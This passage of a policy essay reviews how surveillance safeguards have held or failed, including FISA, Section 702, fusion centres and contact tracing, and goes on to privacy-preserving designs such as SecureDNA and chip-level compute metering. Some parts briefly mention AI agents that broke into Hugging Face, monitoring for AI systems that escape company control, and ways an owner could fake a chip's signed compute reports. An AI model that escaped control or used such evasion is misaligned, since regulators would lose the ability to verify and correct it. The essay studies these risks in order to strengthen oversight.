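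Congress added a court in 1978, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court is less passive than its rejection rate suggests. Critics call it a rubber stamp because it turned down only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but in 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months the judges' questions had led to substantive changes in 24 per cent of cases.

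A bigger weakness is that the judges normally hear only from the government. They approved wiretaps on Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, based on applications with 17 significant errors and omissions. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous essay by Locke Step, argues that the case shows the value of requiring a judge's approval. That is more convincing than some people's conclusion that the requirement is pointless. An inspector general could find the errors because FBI staff had sworn to a written application, which he compared with the evidence line by line. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty.

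The FISA court cannot check surveillance that the government never brings to it. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration collected communications outside the FISA process, which it considered too burdensome. The administration sought the court's approval only after the programme became public in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

### Critics of AI as suspects

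Political targeting already extends to critics of AI. *Fusion centres*, offices where local, state and federal police share intelligence, spread across the United States after 2001 to help catch terrorists. In December 2025 the Philadelphia centre warned police around the country that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the confidential alert in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

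The document drew on a search of social media for hostile posts. The search found someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but the document also cited a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. It acknowledged that there was no specific information about plans to attack any data centre in the area, but still listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and protest, as an indicator of risk. The police could have looked into the one person who wrote about arson without treating a much larger group of critics as a possible source of terrorism.

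In another case that year, local police outside Philadelphia accused a legal-assistance group of belonging to a vast "antifa" conspiracy, Sledge (2026) reports in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa*. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group in his hunt for communists.

Exposure has done little to change fusion centres. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state had paid a private firm for alarming reports on campaigners, including opponents of gas drilling. The centres kept their funding even after a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of their reports in 2012 and found none that had uncovered a terrorist plot.

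Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens. The groups also want the government to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure. If they succeed, companies could also use their channels for reporting rogue agents to report on people who protest against AI.

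### Merged databases

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on Total Information Awareness (TIA). Its designers wanted to search many databases together, including records of purchases, travel, medical care and communications, for patterns that suggested someone was preparing a terrorist attack. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran the program. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court had overturned the verdict.

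One component used software to detect biological attacks by searching for early signs of an outbreak, much as health departments do in syndromic surveillance. The same office was also developing a system to search citizens' personal information, and the justification for both was the threat of a rare and terrible attack.

Congress first barred DARPA from using TIA on Americans without permission, then closed the office in September 2003. But it allowed several listed projects to continue, including the disease-surveillance component, and a classified annex to the budget preserved other tools for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that a research group based at the National Security Agency (NSA) had taken over core parts of TIA under new names, including "Basketball". Research into hiding people's identities from analysts had lost its funding.

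The closure stopped DARPA from openly building one searchable system for everyone's records, but it also moved some of the technology into a secret budget, where fewer people could object, and removed a safeguard. The disease component fared better because legislators could judge it separately. Designers of pathogen monitoring would do well to keep it apart from police and intelligence databases from the start.

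### A secret reading of the law

Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, the FBI could ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court secretly accepted that an entire collection of call records was relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among everyone else's. This was much broader than the ordinary reading of the phrase, which is records connected with a suspect. Telephone companies then sent the NSA daily records of which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anybody said.

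Analysts were supposed to start only from a number that they had good reason to link to terrorism. They could then follow its contacts out to three steps. If each number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches

*75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers*

at the third step. The NSA made searches from about 300 starting numbers in 2012, which at that rate would bring in more than 120 million.

The NSA broke even this rule. In January 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been comparing incoming records every day with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard. Judge Walton wrote that a central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the agency seek approval for each search, but he let the collection continue.

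Some members of Congress knew about the secret interpretation but were not allowed to reveal it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the intelligence committee, could only warn in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law. The public learned in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the court's orders.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not find one case in which the programme's records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The closest case was that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records. The board also concluded,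 by three votes to two, that the programme had no proper legal basis.

The board could only advise, so the programme continued. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled in the ACLU's lawsuit that Congress had never authorised the collection. Section 215 was due to expire less than a month later, which forced Congress to act. The USA Freedom Act, passed on 2 June, ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA could then request only records within two steps of an approved number.

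Even the reformed programme failed. The NSA received more than 534 million records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it announced it was deleting three years of records because the companies had sent some it had no right to hold. The oversight board later put the programme's cost at $100 million and found that it had given the FBI new information only twice. The NSA stopped using the programme, and Congress let the power expire in March 2020.

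### Searching data collected for another purpose

Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad who use American services. The surveillance court approves the procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If a target exchanges emails with an American, the American's messages are stored in the same database as the target's. The FBI can then search that database for the American's name, email address or telephone number without a warrant.

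In April 2022 the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches of data collected by monitoring foreigners. As Locke Step recounts, FBI staff had searched the data for information on Americans, including people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The official count of the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans, both proper and improper, fell from about three million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose by a third to 7,413 in 2025. The drop between 2021 and 2022 was partly due to a change the FBI made to its search system in 2021. The system had included Section 702 data by default, so staff could search it without meaning to. After the change, they had to choose to include it.

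Congress made that change law in 2024, in an act with 56 reforms. According to the Congressional Research Service, a supervisor or lawyer must now approve a search for an American beforehand, except in an emergency, and the person searching must write down the facts that justify the search. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists. The FBI may no longer search the data solely for evidence of crime, with narrow exceptions, and staff who repeatedly break the rules must lose access.

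The act also expanded surveillance. It added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, required that agencies be able to use the data to vet foreign travellers, and widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, supporters and critics disagree even about what the numbers show. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that widespread improper searching had stopped. He also described a filter that let FBI staff pick out messages involving particular people. The bureau had not treated using this filter as a search, so the official count depends on what the FBI chooses to call a search.

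Language models could make the count still less informative. If an employee needs ten minutes to read one person's messages, reading a million people's messages would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 staff working for a year, and cost $17 million at $100 an hour. If each person's messages came to 10,000 tokens, a language model would have to read ten billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at the price Bollinger and colleagues gave for a busy agent. People would then lose the protection that the shortage of human readers had given them, though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

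The 2024 act covers part of this problem. An FBI lawyer must approve searches that use "batch job technology", which runs many search terms at once, or any successor to it. A language model running thousands of searches would probably qualify. But most of the restrictions apply when someone searches for a particular American. An analyst with a foreign-intelligence purpose might ask a model which people in the database had discussed a certain protest, and get a list of Americans without typing anyone's name. It is unclear whether the approval rules would apply to that question.

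In February 2025 a federal judge found the warrantless searches unlawful in one case, ruling that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American or a permanent resident. She still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting legally.

### An expiry date that did not end collection

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the law every few years. In April 2026 it passed two short extensions while members argued over warrants. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a longer renewal that the House had passed, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Six days later the House rejected even a three-week extension, and the law expired on 12 June.

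The warrant dispute was only partly responsible. Many legislators who had trusted the agencies with these powers were unwilling to extend that trust to Bill Pulte, a housing regulator loyal to Trump who was due to become acting director of national intelligence (DNI). House Democrats refused to support any extension while he was due to take the post. Republican leaders were uneasy too. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (quoted in McDaniel, 2026).

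Collection continued after the law expired. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such an approval stays in force after the law expires. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the expiry date. Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He warned that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

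At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not renewed the law. Clayton, the attorney general and the head of the CIA had asked it to act by 9 December, and some senators wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would prevent a proper debate and a separate vote on warrants. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted a renewal before his party took control of Congress in January, and warned Republicans that the next version would be "a very different 702".

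If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do that for 350,000 people. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Under such an order, surveillance would have continued on the president's authority after the statute expired.

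*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that under any of the proposed warrant rules, the government could still search the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. That matters for any monitoring for rogue AI through American cloud and AI companies, since many of their customers live outside the United States.

### Contact tracing and the police

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones and small tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded each encounter. The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data was purely for contact tracing. By the end of the year nearly four in five residents had joined, partly because the government planned to require it for entry to many public places.

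In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under their ordinary powers to demand evidence. They had already done so in a murder investigation. An older law overrode the promise, so this function creep required no secret programme or rogue officer. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of that law when he made the promise.

The next month, parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could face a fine or up to two years in prison. The law gave people more protection than the original promise had, but it also kept an exception for police that the government had said did not exist. That exception lasted until Singapore shut TraceTogether down in 2023.

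A complete ban can fail as well. German law forbade the police to use contact-tracing data. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall still obtained the details of 21 people from Luca, an app that recorded visits to restaurants and bars. The local health office helped them retrieve the data. Prosecutors apologised after journalists found out.

This kind of reuse can also damage disease control. People who expect the police to read their health records have a reason to avoid the app or the clinic, and outbreaks are harder to find among those who do.

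### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. But many phone apps also collect location data, which brokers sell. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought this data and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. The NSA later confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet connections.

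In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that commercially available data covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies once had to gather through targeted surveillance. With phone locations, for example, an agency could identify every person at a protest. A government could also buy data to look for possible bioterrorists or owners of unusual numbers of AI chips without a new surveillance law.

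Attempts to restrict these purchases have achieved little. The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to require a court order for them, but the Senate never voted on the bill. That December, the Federal Trade Commission restricted sales of sensitive location data by a broker that had supplied federal agencies, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The groups that wrote to Congress in November 2026 asked it to address data purchases as well as Section 702.

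Purchased data was also part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. In February 2026 Amodei published a statement refusing to let the department use Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and said it had no interest in spying on Americans at scale. Amodei replied, in effect, that "lawful" was too weak a limit. The government may legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

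The department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company went to court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department, then amended it to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance using purchased data. A supplier's refusal can therefore win better terms, but only if its competitors insist on similar ones.

### The agencies' case

Intelligence officials have a much better case for Section 702 than they had for the telephone records programme. The oversight board reviewed both in 2014 and found about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first led the authorities to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2009, for instance, an email to an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan exposed Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway. The board's favourable findings deserve some trust because it was so critical of the telephone programme.

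The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. That figure doesn't measure how much intelligence officials would lose if they had to rely on other sources. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reports that officials also credit Section 702 with stopping ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure. If they are right, it would be relevant to attacks by AI agents.

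The arguments for searching the data for Americans without a warrant are less persuasive. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, argued that the government should not need separate permission to look at information it already holds legally. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, said that agents usually search early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Wray's point is serious because a warning about a pathogen or a spreading AI system might begin with one unexplained name. But an exception for emergencies would cover many of those cases, and the rest include the sort of search that went wrong before 2022. In 2023 a majority of the oversight board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans.

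Officials also deserve credit for reporting many of their own violations. The government told the court about the NSA's list of numbers in 2009, Justice Department auditors found many of the FBI's improper searches, and the NSA announced the faulty records in 2018. The violations usually happened because staff misunderstood the rules or used badly designed software, and few involved a plot against the public. But self-reporting came late. By 2009 the NSA had been misusing its list for more than two years, and the people whose records it searched never found out.

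### Which checks stopped misuse

None of these programmes became the permanent tyranny that Caplan worries about. The restraints on them varied greatly in how much they achieved.

| Check | What it achieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FBI guidelines of 1976 | Helped to cut domestic investigations sharply, until later attorneys general loosened them | Stopped misuse for a time |
| Public court ruling and expiry date, 2015 | Pushed Congress to end bulk collection of telephone records | Stopped the programme after nine years |
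| Opt-in searches and prior approval at the FBI | Accompanied a fall in searches for Americans from about three million in 2021 to 7,413 in 2025 | Stopped much misuse |
| Closure of the TIA office | Ended the open project, while parts continued in secret | Partly failed |
| Leaks, burglary and the Church Committee | Exposed programmes that had run for years | Revealed misuse |
| Oversight board's report of 2014 | Showed that the telephone records had little value | Revealed misuse |
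| Surveillance court | Restricted the NSA in 2009, but had approved the secret interpretation | Mixed |
| Secret briefings to Congress | Left informed members unable to warn the public | Failed |
| Expiry of Section 702, 2026 | Left collection running for at least nine months | Has not stopped collection |
| Singapore's promise about TraceTogether | Gave way to an existing police power | Failed |

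The most effective checks either removed the data or required staff to take a step before viewing it. Unlike a Senate inquiry, a rule that staff must enter a reason or tick a box applies to every search, including those no journalist will hear about. Public exposure mattered because it led people to adopt such rules. Where exposure brought only an apology, as with Pennsylvania's reports on campaigners, similar monitoring soon returned.

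Internal rules work only while someone enforces them. In May 2025 the FBI closed the office it had created to audit its use of surveillance powers and moved the work to another division. That January, Trump had removed three of the oversight board's members, leaving one. The board needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer adopt reports like those of 2014 and 2023. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

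Even with all its members, the board would have been a poor fit for the new threats, because Congress told it to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. It could examine a programme aimed at terrorists who have an engineered virus, but a programme to find AI systems that had escaped a company's control might fall outside its authority if no terrorist was involved.

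## Rules and technical designs meant to prevent misuse

New kinds of monitoring would need their own rules. Lawyers and civil liberties groups wrote most of the rules that could serve as models, which cover wiretaps, health records and contact tracing. Engineers have instead designed systems that can show officials only what they need to see.

### Limits written into law

In May 2020, Australia's parliament passed a law that set unusually complete limits on COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. Officials could use the app's data for almost nothing except tracing contacts, and anyone who misused it faced up to five years in prison. The law also overrode any other Australian law that might have let someone demand the data, closing the kind of gap that let Singapore's police obtain TraceTogether records. The privacy commissioner took complaints and reported every six months, and the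 government had to delete the data once it no longer needed the app.

The limits on the data largely held. Intelligence agencies picked up some of it while intercepting other communications, but their inspector-general found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The app itself was close to useless. By the time the government shut it down in August 2022, it had cost about A$21 million and found 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed.

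For AI, Sastry and colleagues recommend that officials periodically review which chips their proposed controls cover. Otherwise, a limit written for today's supercomputers might one day apply to ordinary office computers.

Some proposals separate the people who collect data from those who can punish, to keep data gathered for one purpose from being used for another. A 2023 National Academies report on sewage monitoring called for a firewall to keep the data from law enforcement. Under the European Commission's original plan for message scanning, companies would search the messages, a new EU centre would discard baseless reports, and the police would act on the rest.

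Bollinger and colleagues want an AI monitoring body that is independent of developers and does not rely on industry money. This addresses a different misuse, in which a company plays down its own accidents. The body would give early warning and work with government AI safety institutes to get data that companies do not publish.

But each handover between separate bodies takes time. The delay matters little for a weekly sewage sample, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than a day. An AI monitoring system divided among several bodies would probably have to let whoever sees the alert first order a short pause.

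Outside audits of search logs are meant to guard against employees who look up people they know and agencies that read their powers too broadly. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, and could show them its log of reviewers' access to retained chats. For government searches, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed in 2018 that courts, agencies and companies publicly post a sealed digital record of every secret surveillance order. Outsiders could not read the orders, but could check that officials had followed the procedure and could calculate totals. The proposal was about wiretaps, but a similar method could produce figures that OpenAI's reports lack, such as how many government requests concerned biological weapons.

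Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency powers from outlasting the emergency. In April 2020 the ACLU asked for contact-tracing systems to have an exit strategy. Collection under Section 702 continued after that law expired, so any new expiry clause should also end existing approvals and set a date for deleting the data.

Remedies for people wrongly flagged are harder to provide, since people can't appeal a flag they don't know about. When OpenAI closes an account, the user at least knows there is a decision to appeal. The Commission's scanning plan would have required companies to notify the users they reported, generally after three months, and explain how to complain. The delay was meant to avoid alerting real offenders while the police investigated.

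### Letting citizens watch the watchers

David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction writer, proposed a more radical safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to become so cheap that no law could keep them out of public places, which left the question of who would control them. He imagined one city where only the police can see the footage and another where any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police stations. Brin preferred the second city because officials there could not abuse people unobserved.

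Phone cameras have since given citizens some of this power. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident, but a teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who sees a citizen's papers can arrest her, while she gains very little from seeing his. Brin replied that people have only ever restrained the powerful by being able to see what they do. Both have a point, but Schneier's objection is more serious for large-scale monitoring, because someone who learns that an official has searched her messages still needs a court or a newspaper willing to take her side.

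Complete openness would also be dangerous, because if anyone could read every DNA order, companies would lose trade secrets and attackers might learn which sequences to seek. Brin's idea is therefore better suited to officials' conduct, such as how many searches they make and why, than to the data they hold.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) proposes a middle way between secrecy and openness. A system's designers decide in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. A sniffer dog is a low-technology example, because its handler learns whether a suitcase contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

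Three problems usually make it hard to limit oversight to the information it needs. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Facts also come bundled together, so a customer proving her age at a bar has to show a licence with her address on it. An overseer appointed to deal with both problems sees everything, so someone else has to check that the overseer doesn't misuse it.

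Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | Typical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information cannot read it | The envelope | Encryption that allows calculations on hidden data |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the answer to the hidden information | Leaving private details out | Small random errors added to statistics |
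| Input verification | The information comes from the claimed source | The signature | Digital signatures |
| Output verification | The processor ran the agreed calculation correctly | A wax seal | Mathematical proofs and signed reports from hardware |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the agreed approvals | A safe with a combination lock | Control split among several parties |

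A system that lacks one part can fail even if the others work. For example, a hospital could get input privacy by keeping its records encrypted while an AI company trained a model on them, but people might still recover some of the records from the finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a large body of research on such attacks and notes that the best protections make the model less useful.

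Some of these safeguards are already in use or planned for overseeing AI. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a project involving three governments, Twitter and Microsoft. The project was meant to let outside researchers examine the companies' recommendation algorithms by running approved calculations on them, without receiving a copy.

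### Checking a DNA order without reading it

Cryptographic screening of DNA orders has to hide the customer's order from the screener and the hazard list from the customer. An attacker could use the list to avoid detection or learn about a newly discovered threat. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system meant to keep both secret. Its designers come from America, Europe, Israel and China, and took no government money in order to stay neutral.

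SecureDNA compares DNA orders with a list of hazardous sequences after scrambling both with a one-way formula that uses a secret key. Without a key in the formula, an attacker could scramble every possible piece of DNA and look for matches, because the pieces are short. The key helps only if neither the supplier nor the holder of the list knows it, so SecureDNA keeps it on separate servers that have no access to the orders.

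1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number, *M*.
2. It raises *M* to a random power, *β*, and sends the result, *M^β*, to the key servers. This is called blinding, because the random power hides *M*.
3. The key servers raise that number to their secret power, *k*, and return *M^(βk)*.
4. The supplier removes *β*, which leaves *M^k*.
5. It sends *M^k* to a database server, which holds the hazard list converted with the same key. If the number is there, the piece of DNA is on the list.
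6. The database server replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied". It adds a signed and dated record of which version of the list it used, so that the supplier can later prove it screened the order.

An example with small numbers shows how the blinding cancels out. *M* is 2, the random power is 3, the key is 7, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The supplier sends 2³, which is 8. The key servers raise 8 to the seventh power and get 12. The supplier then raises 12 to the fourth power, which undoes the cubing in this arithmetic, and gets 13. Raising 2 directly to the seventh power also gives 13. The key servers received only the 8, and the database server only the 13. In the real system, the numbers are so large that nobody could work backwards by trying every possibility.

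A single key server would still be dangerous, because whoever controlled it could use the key to work out both the orders and the list. SecureDNA splits the key using a method that one of its designers, Adi Shamir, published in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, it can be the starting height of a line that rises by 3 at each step. Three servers each receive one height from the first three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two heights determine the line and therefore the key. The first two, for instance, give 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One height reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could start anywhere.

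The servers never need to put the key back together. The first applies the power 20 and the second the power −13, and when the supplier multiplies their replies, the powers add up to 7. Baum and colleagues illustrate the design with five servers, any three of which must take part. A hacker who took over one or two would learn nothing about the key, and two could break down without stopping the service. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a hacker would have to steal shares from three of them before the next replacement.

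The database server still receives a little information about each order, namely its length, whether it may share pieces with other orders, and any listed hazard it matches. A customer who sent enough test orders could start to reconstruct the list of hazards, so the system limits the number of queries and its staff look for unusual patterns.

SecureDNA has been running since late 2022. Baum and colleagues tested it on 67 million letters of DNA that suppliers in America, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so they found no random false alarms. BioWatch's tests had no false positives in much the same sense. But the customers whose genes SecureDNA would have refused were presumably ordinary researchers, so almost all the refusals would be false alarms for an investigator looking for plotters.

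A laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus can get its order through by attaching an electronic permit. Its biosafety officer signs the permit, and the researcher confirms their identity with a hardware key or a one-time code. When the order goes through, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the officer and the institution's lawyers. The designers expect the system to refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide at first, few enough for people to sort out by telephone.

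In an independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) judged that the blinding protects the privacy of orders well, even if the encryption on the connection fails. They were less convinced by the protection of the list, and found a weakness in how the servers checked who was contacting them. SecureDNA fixed this weakness in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code. The reviewers also point out that the SecureDNA Foundation issues all the top-level certificates and distributes the software. Users therefore still have to trust that one organisation, even though the key is split.

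Adoption therefore lags far behind the technology. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have any screening that outsiders can identify. Large suppliers are better covered, since members of a voluntary industry group make an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and have agreed to screen it.

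### Signed reports from chips

Regulators who set limits on AI training currently rely on figures from the companies themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could supply these figures instead.

1. A security module in the chip creates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the module, and the regulator records the public one.
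2. Meters on the chip count its operations or clock cycles.
3. A *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of the processor that the owner's software is not supposed to be able to alter, reads the meters.
4. The security module signs the total with the private key.
5. The regulator uses the public key to confirm that the total came from that chip, then adds up the totals from all the chips in the training run.

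Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three days and reach 10²⁶, the threshold in an American reporting rule that the government revoked in 2025, in 29 days. The regulator would receive a count of operations for each chip, but not the model, the training data or anything a user had typed. A rival could still infer from the total that a company was training something large, so a more private version would report only whether the run had passed the threshold.

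The signature proves that a particular chip produced the number, but not that the owner reported every chip. The regulator would also need a chip registry and a way to check which chips were connected.

On-chip metering is years from use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it as still requiring research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that engineers could adapt, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

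The main difficulty is that chip security normally protects the owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker and has physical access to the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from the enclaves of current server processors. An owner with such a key could sign false reports. Ansari would accept chips that reveal tampering even if they can't prevent it, much as seals do for nuclear inspectors.

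O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could also erase its keys or disable itself when its sensors detect tampering. But if each chip's sensors gave one false alarm a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

Cloud providers could do some of the monitoring now by using their billing records to alert a regulator when a customer approaches a threshold. Ansari rates such records as ready to use. The records depend on the provider's honesty and do not cover companies with their own data centres.

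Secure enclaves are better developed for running finished models than for measuring training. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that tie an answer to a particular model and to inputs that stay hidden. A chatbot company could use a similar system to prove that only the agreed classifier had read a conversation, but this would not show what the classifier tends to flag.

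### What a government could still do

Cryptography can limit a monitoring system to answering an agreed question, but it cannot stop a government from changing the question. Trask and colleagues concede that their tools are "morally agnostic". If the police wanted to know which phones had been at a certain protest, a system with all five parts could give them a correct list and leak nothing else, but this would not protect the protesters.

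Chips could be repurposed in the same way. The parts that would count a chip's operations could also help report its location or stop it from working without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues discuss both uses, and warn that giving regulators too much information and power would create its own dangers. Manufacturers could build the hardware to perform only one fixed check, so that a government would have to wait for new chips to check anything else. But O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms that engineers can adapt as AI changes, and a government could use that flexibility to widen the monitoring.

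A government could also order the key holders to cooperate. Designers propose placing the holders in different jurisdictions so that no single court can compel enough of them. Bluemke and colleagues would also share control with outside bodies, such as groups that defend vulnerable people. Requiring more servers to take part makes it harder for a government to obtain the key but easier for it to shut the service down. The table assumes five servers, each in a different country.

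| Servers that must take part | Governments needed to obtain the key | Governments needed to stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of the five protects equally well against both dangers. The protection is weaker if one country hosts several servers, or if some of the governments are close intelligence allies. Baum and colleagues do not say which countries should host SecureDNA's servers, and in their prototype SecureDNA ran all three servers itself on Amazon's cloud. A government might not need the key, because it could require a DNA supplier to hand over its order book, which the supplier can read.

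Technical protection can at least make government orders for access to data harder to hide. In early 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a secret order for access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British users, and the dispute became public.

Baum and colleagues also raise the possibility of storing scrambled copies of past orders and dividing the old keys among trusted parties. After a catastrophe, those parties would release the keys so that investigators could find out who had ordered the DNA. This system might deter some attackers and would provide valuable evidence. It would also create an archive of what every laboratory had bought, and somebody would have to decide what counted as a catastrophe.

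The third danger is that officials add things to the list that do not belong there. As safeguards, designers propose publishing the code and making changes to the list visible. SecureDNA publishes its code apart from the part that generates the list, and Sherman and colleagues found the weakness partly because they could read that code. Making changes visible is harder to reconcile with security. SecureDNA's staff update the list daily, and its designers hope that scientists will eventually be able to add a new threat without revealing it to other contributors. This secrecy would keep the information from attackers, but it would also make improper entries invisible to others.

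A compromise would be to publish a digital fingerprint of each new version, the number of entries added and the general reason for adding them, while reviewers from several countries inspect the entries in private. Baum and colleagues mention only one approved curator for secret additions, which seems too few. The problem was small in 2024, when every entry concerned a publicly known hazard.

SecureDNA checks only genetic sequences, which limits the harm that a bad entry in its list could do. Such an entry might block a laboratory's order or reveal what the laboratory was studying, but a government could not use a list of genetic sequences to find its critics. Whoever controls a classifier that reads conversations, however, can retrain it to look for any subject.

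## Who would run a global monitoring system

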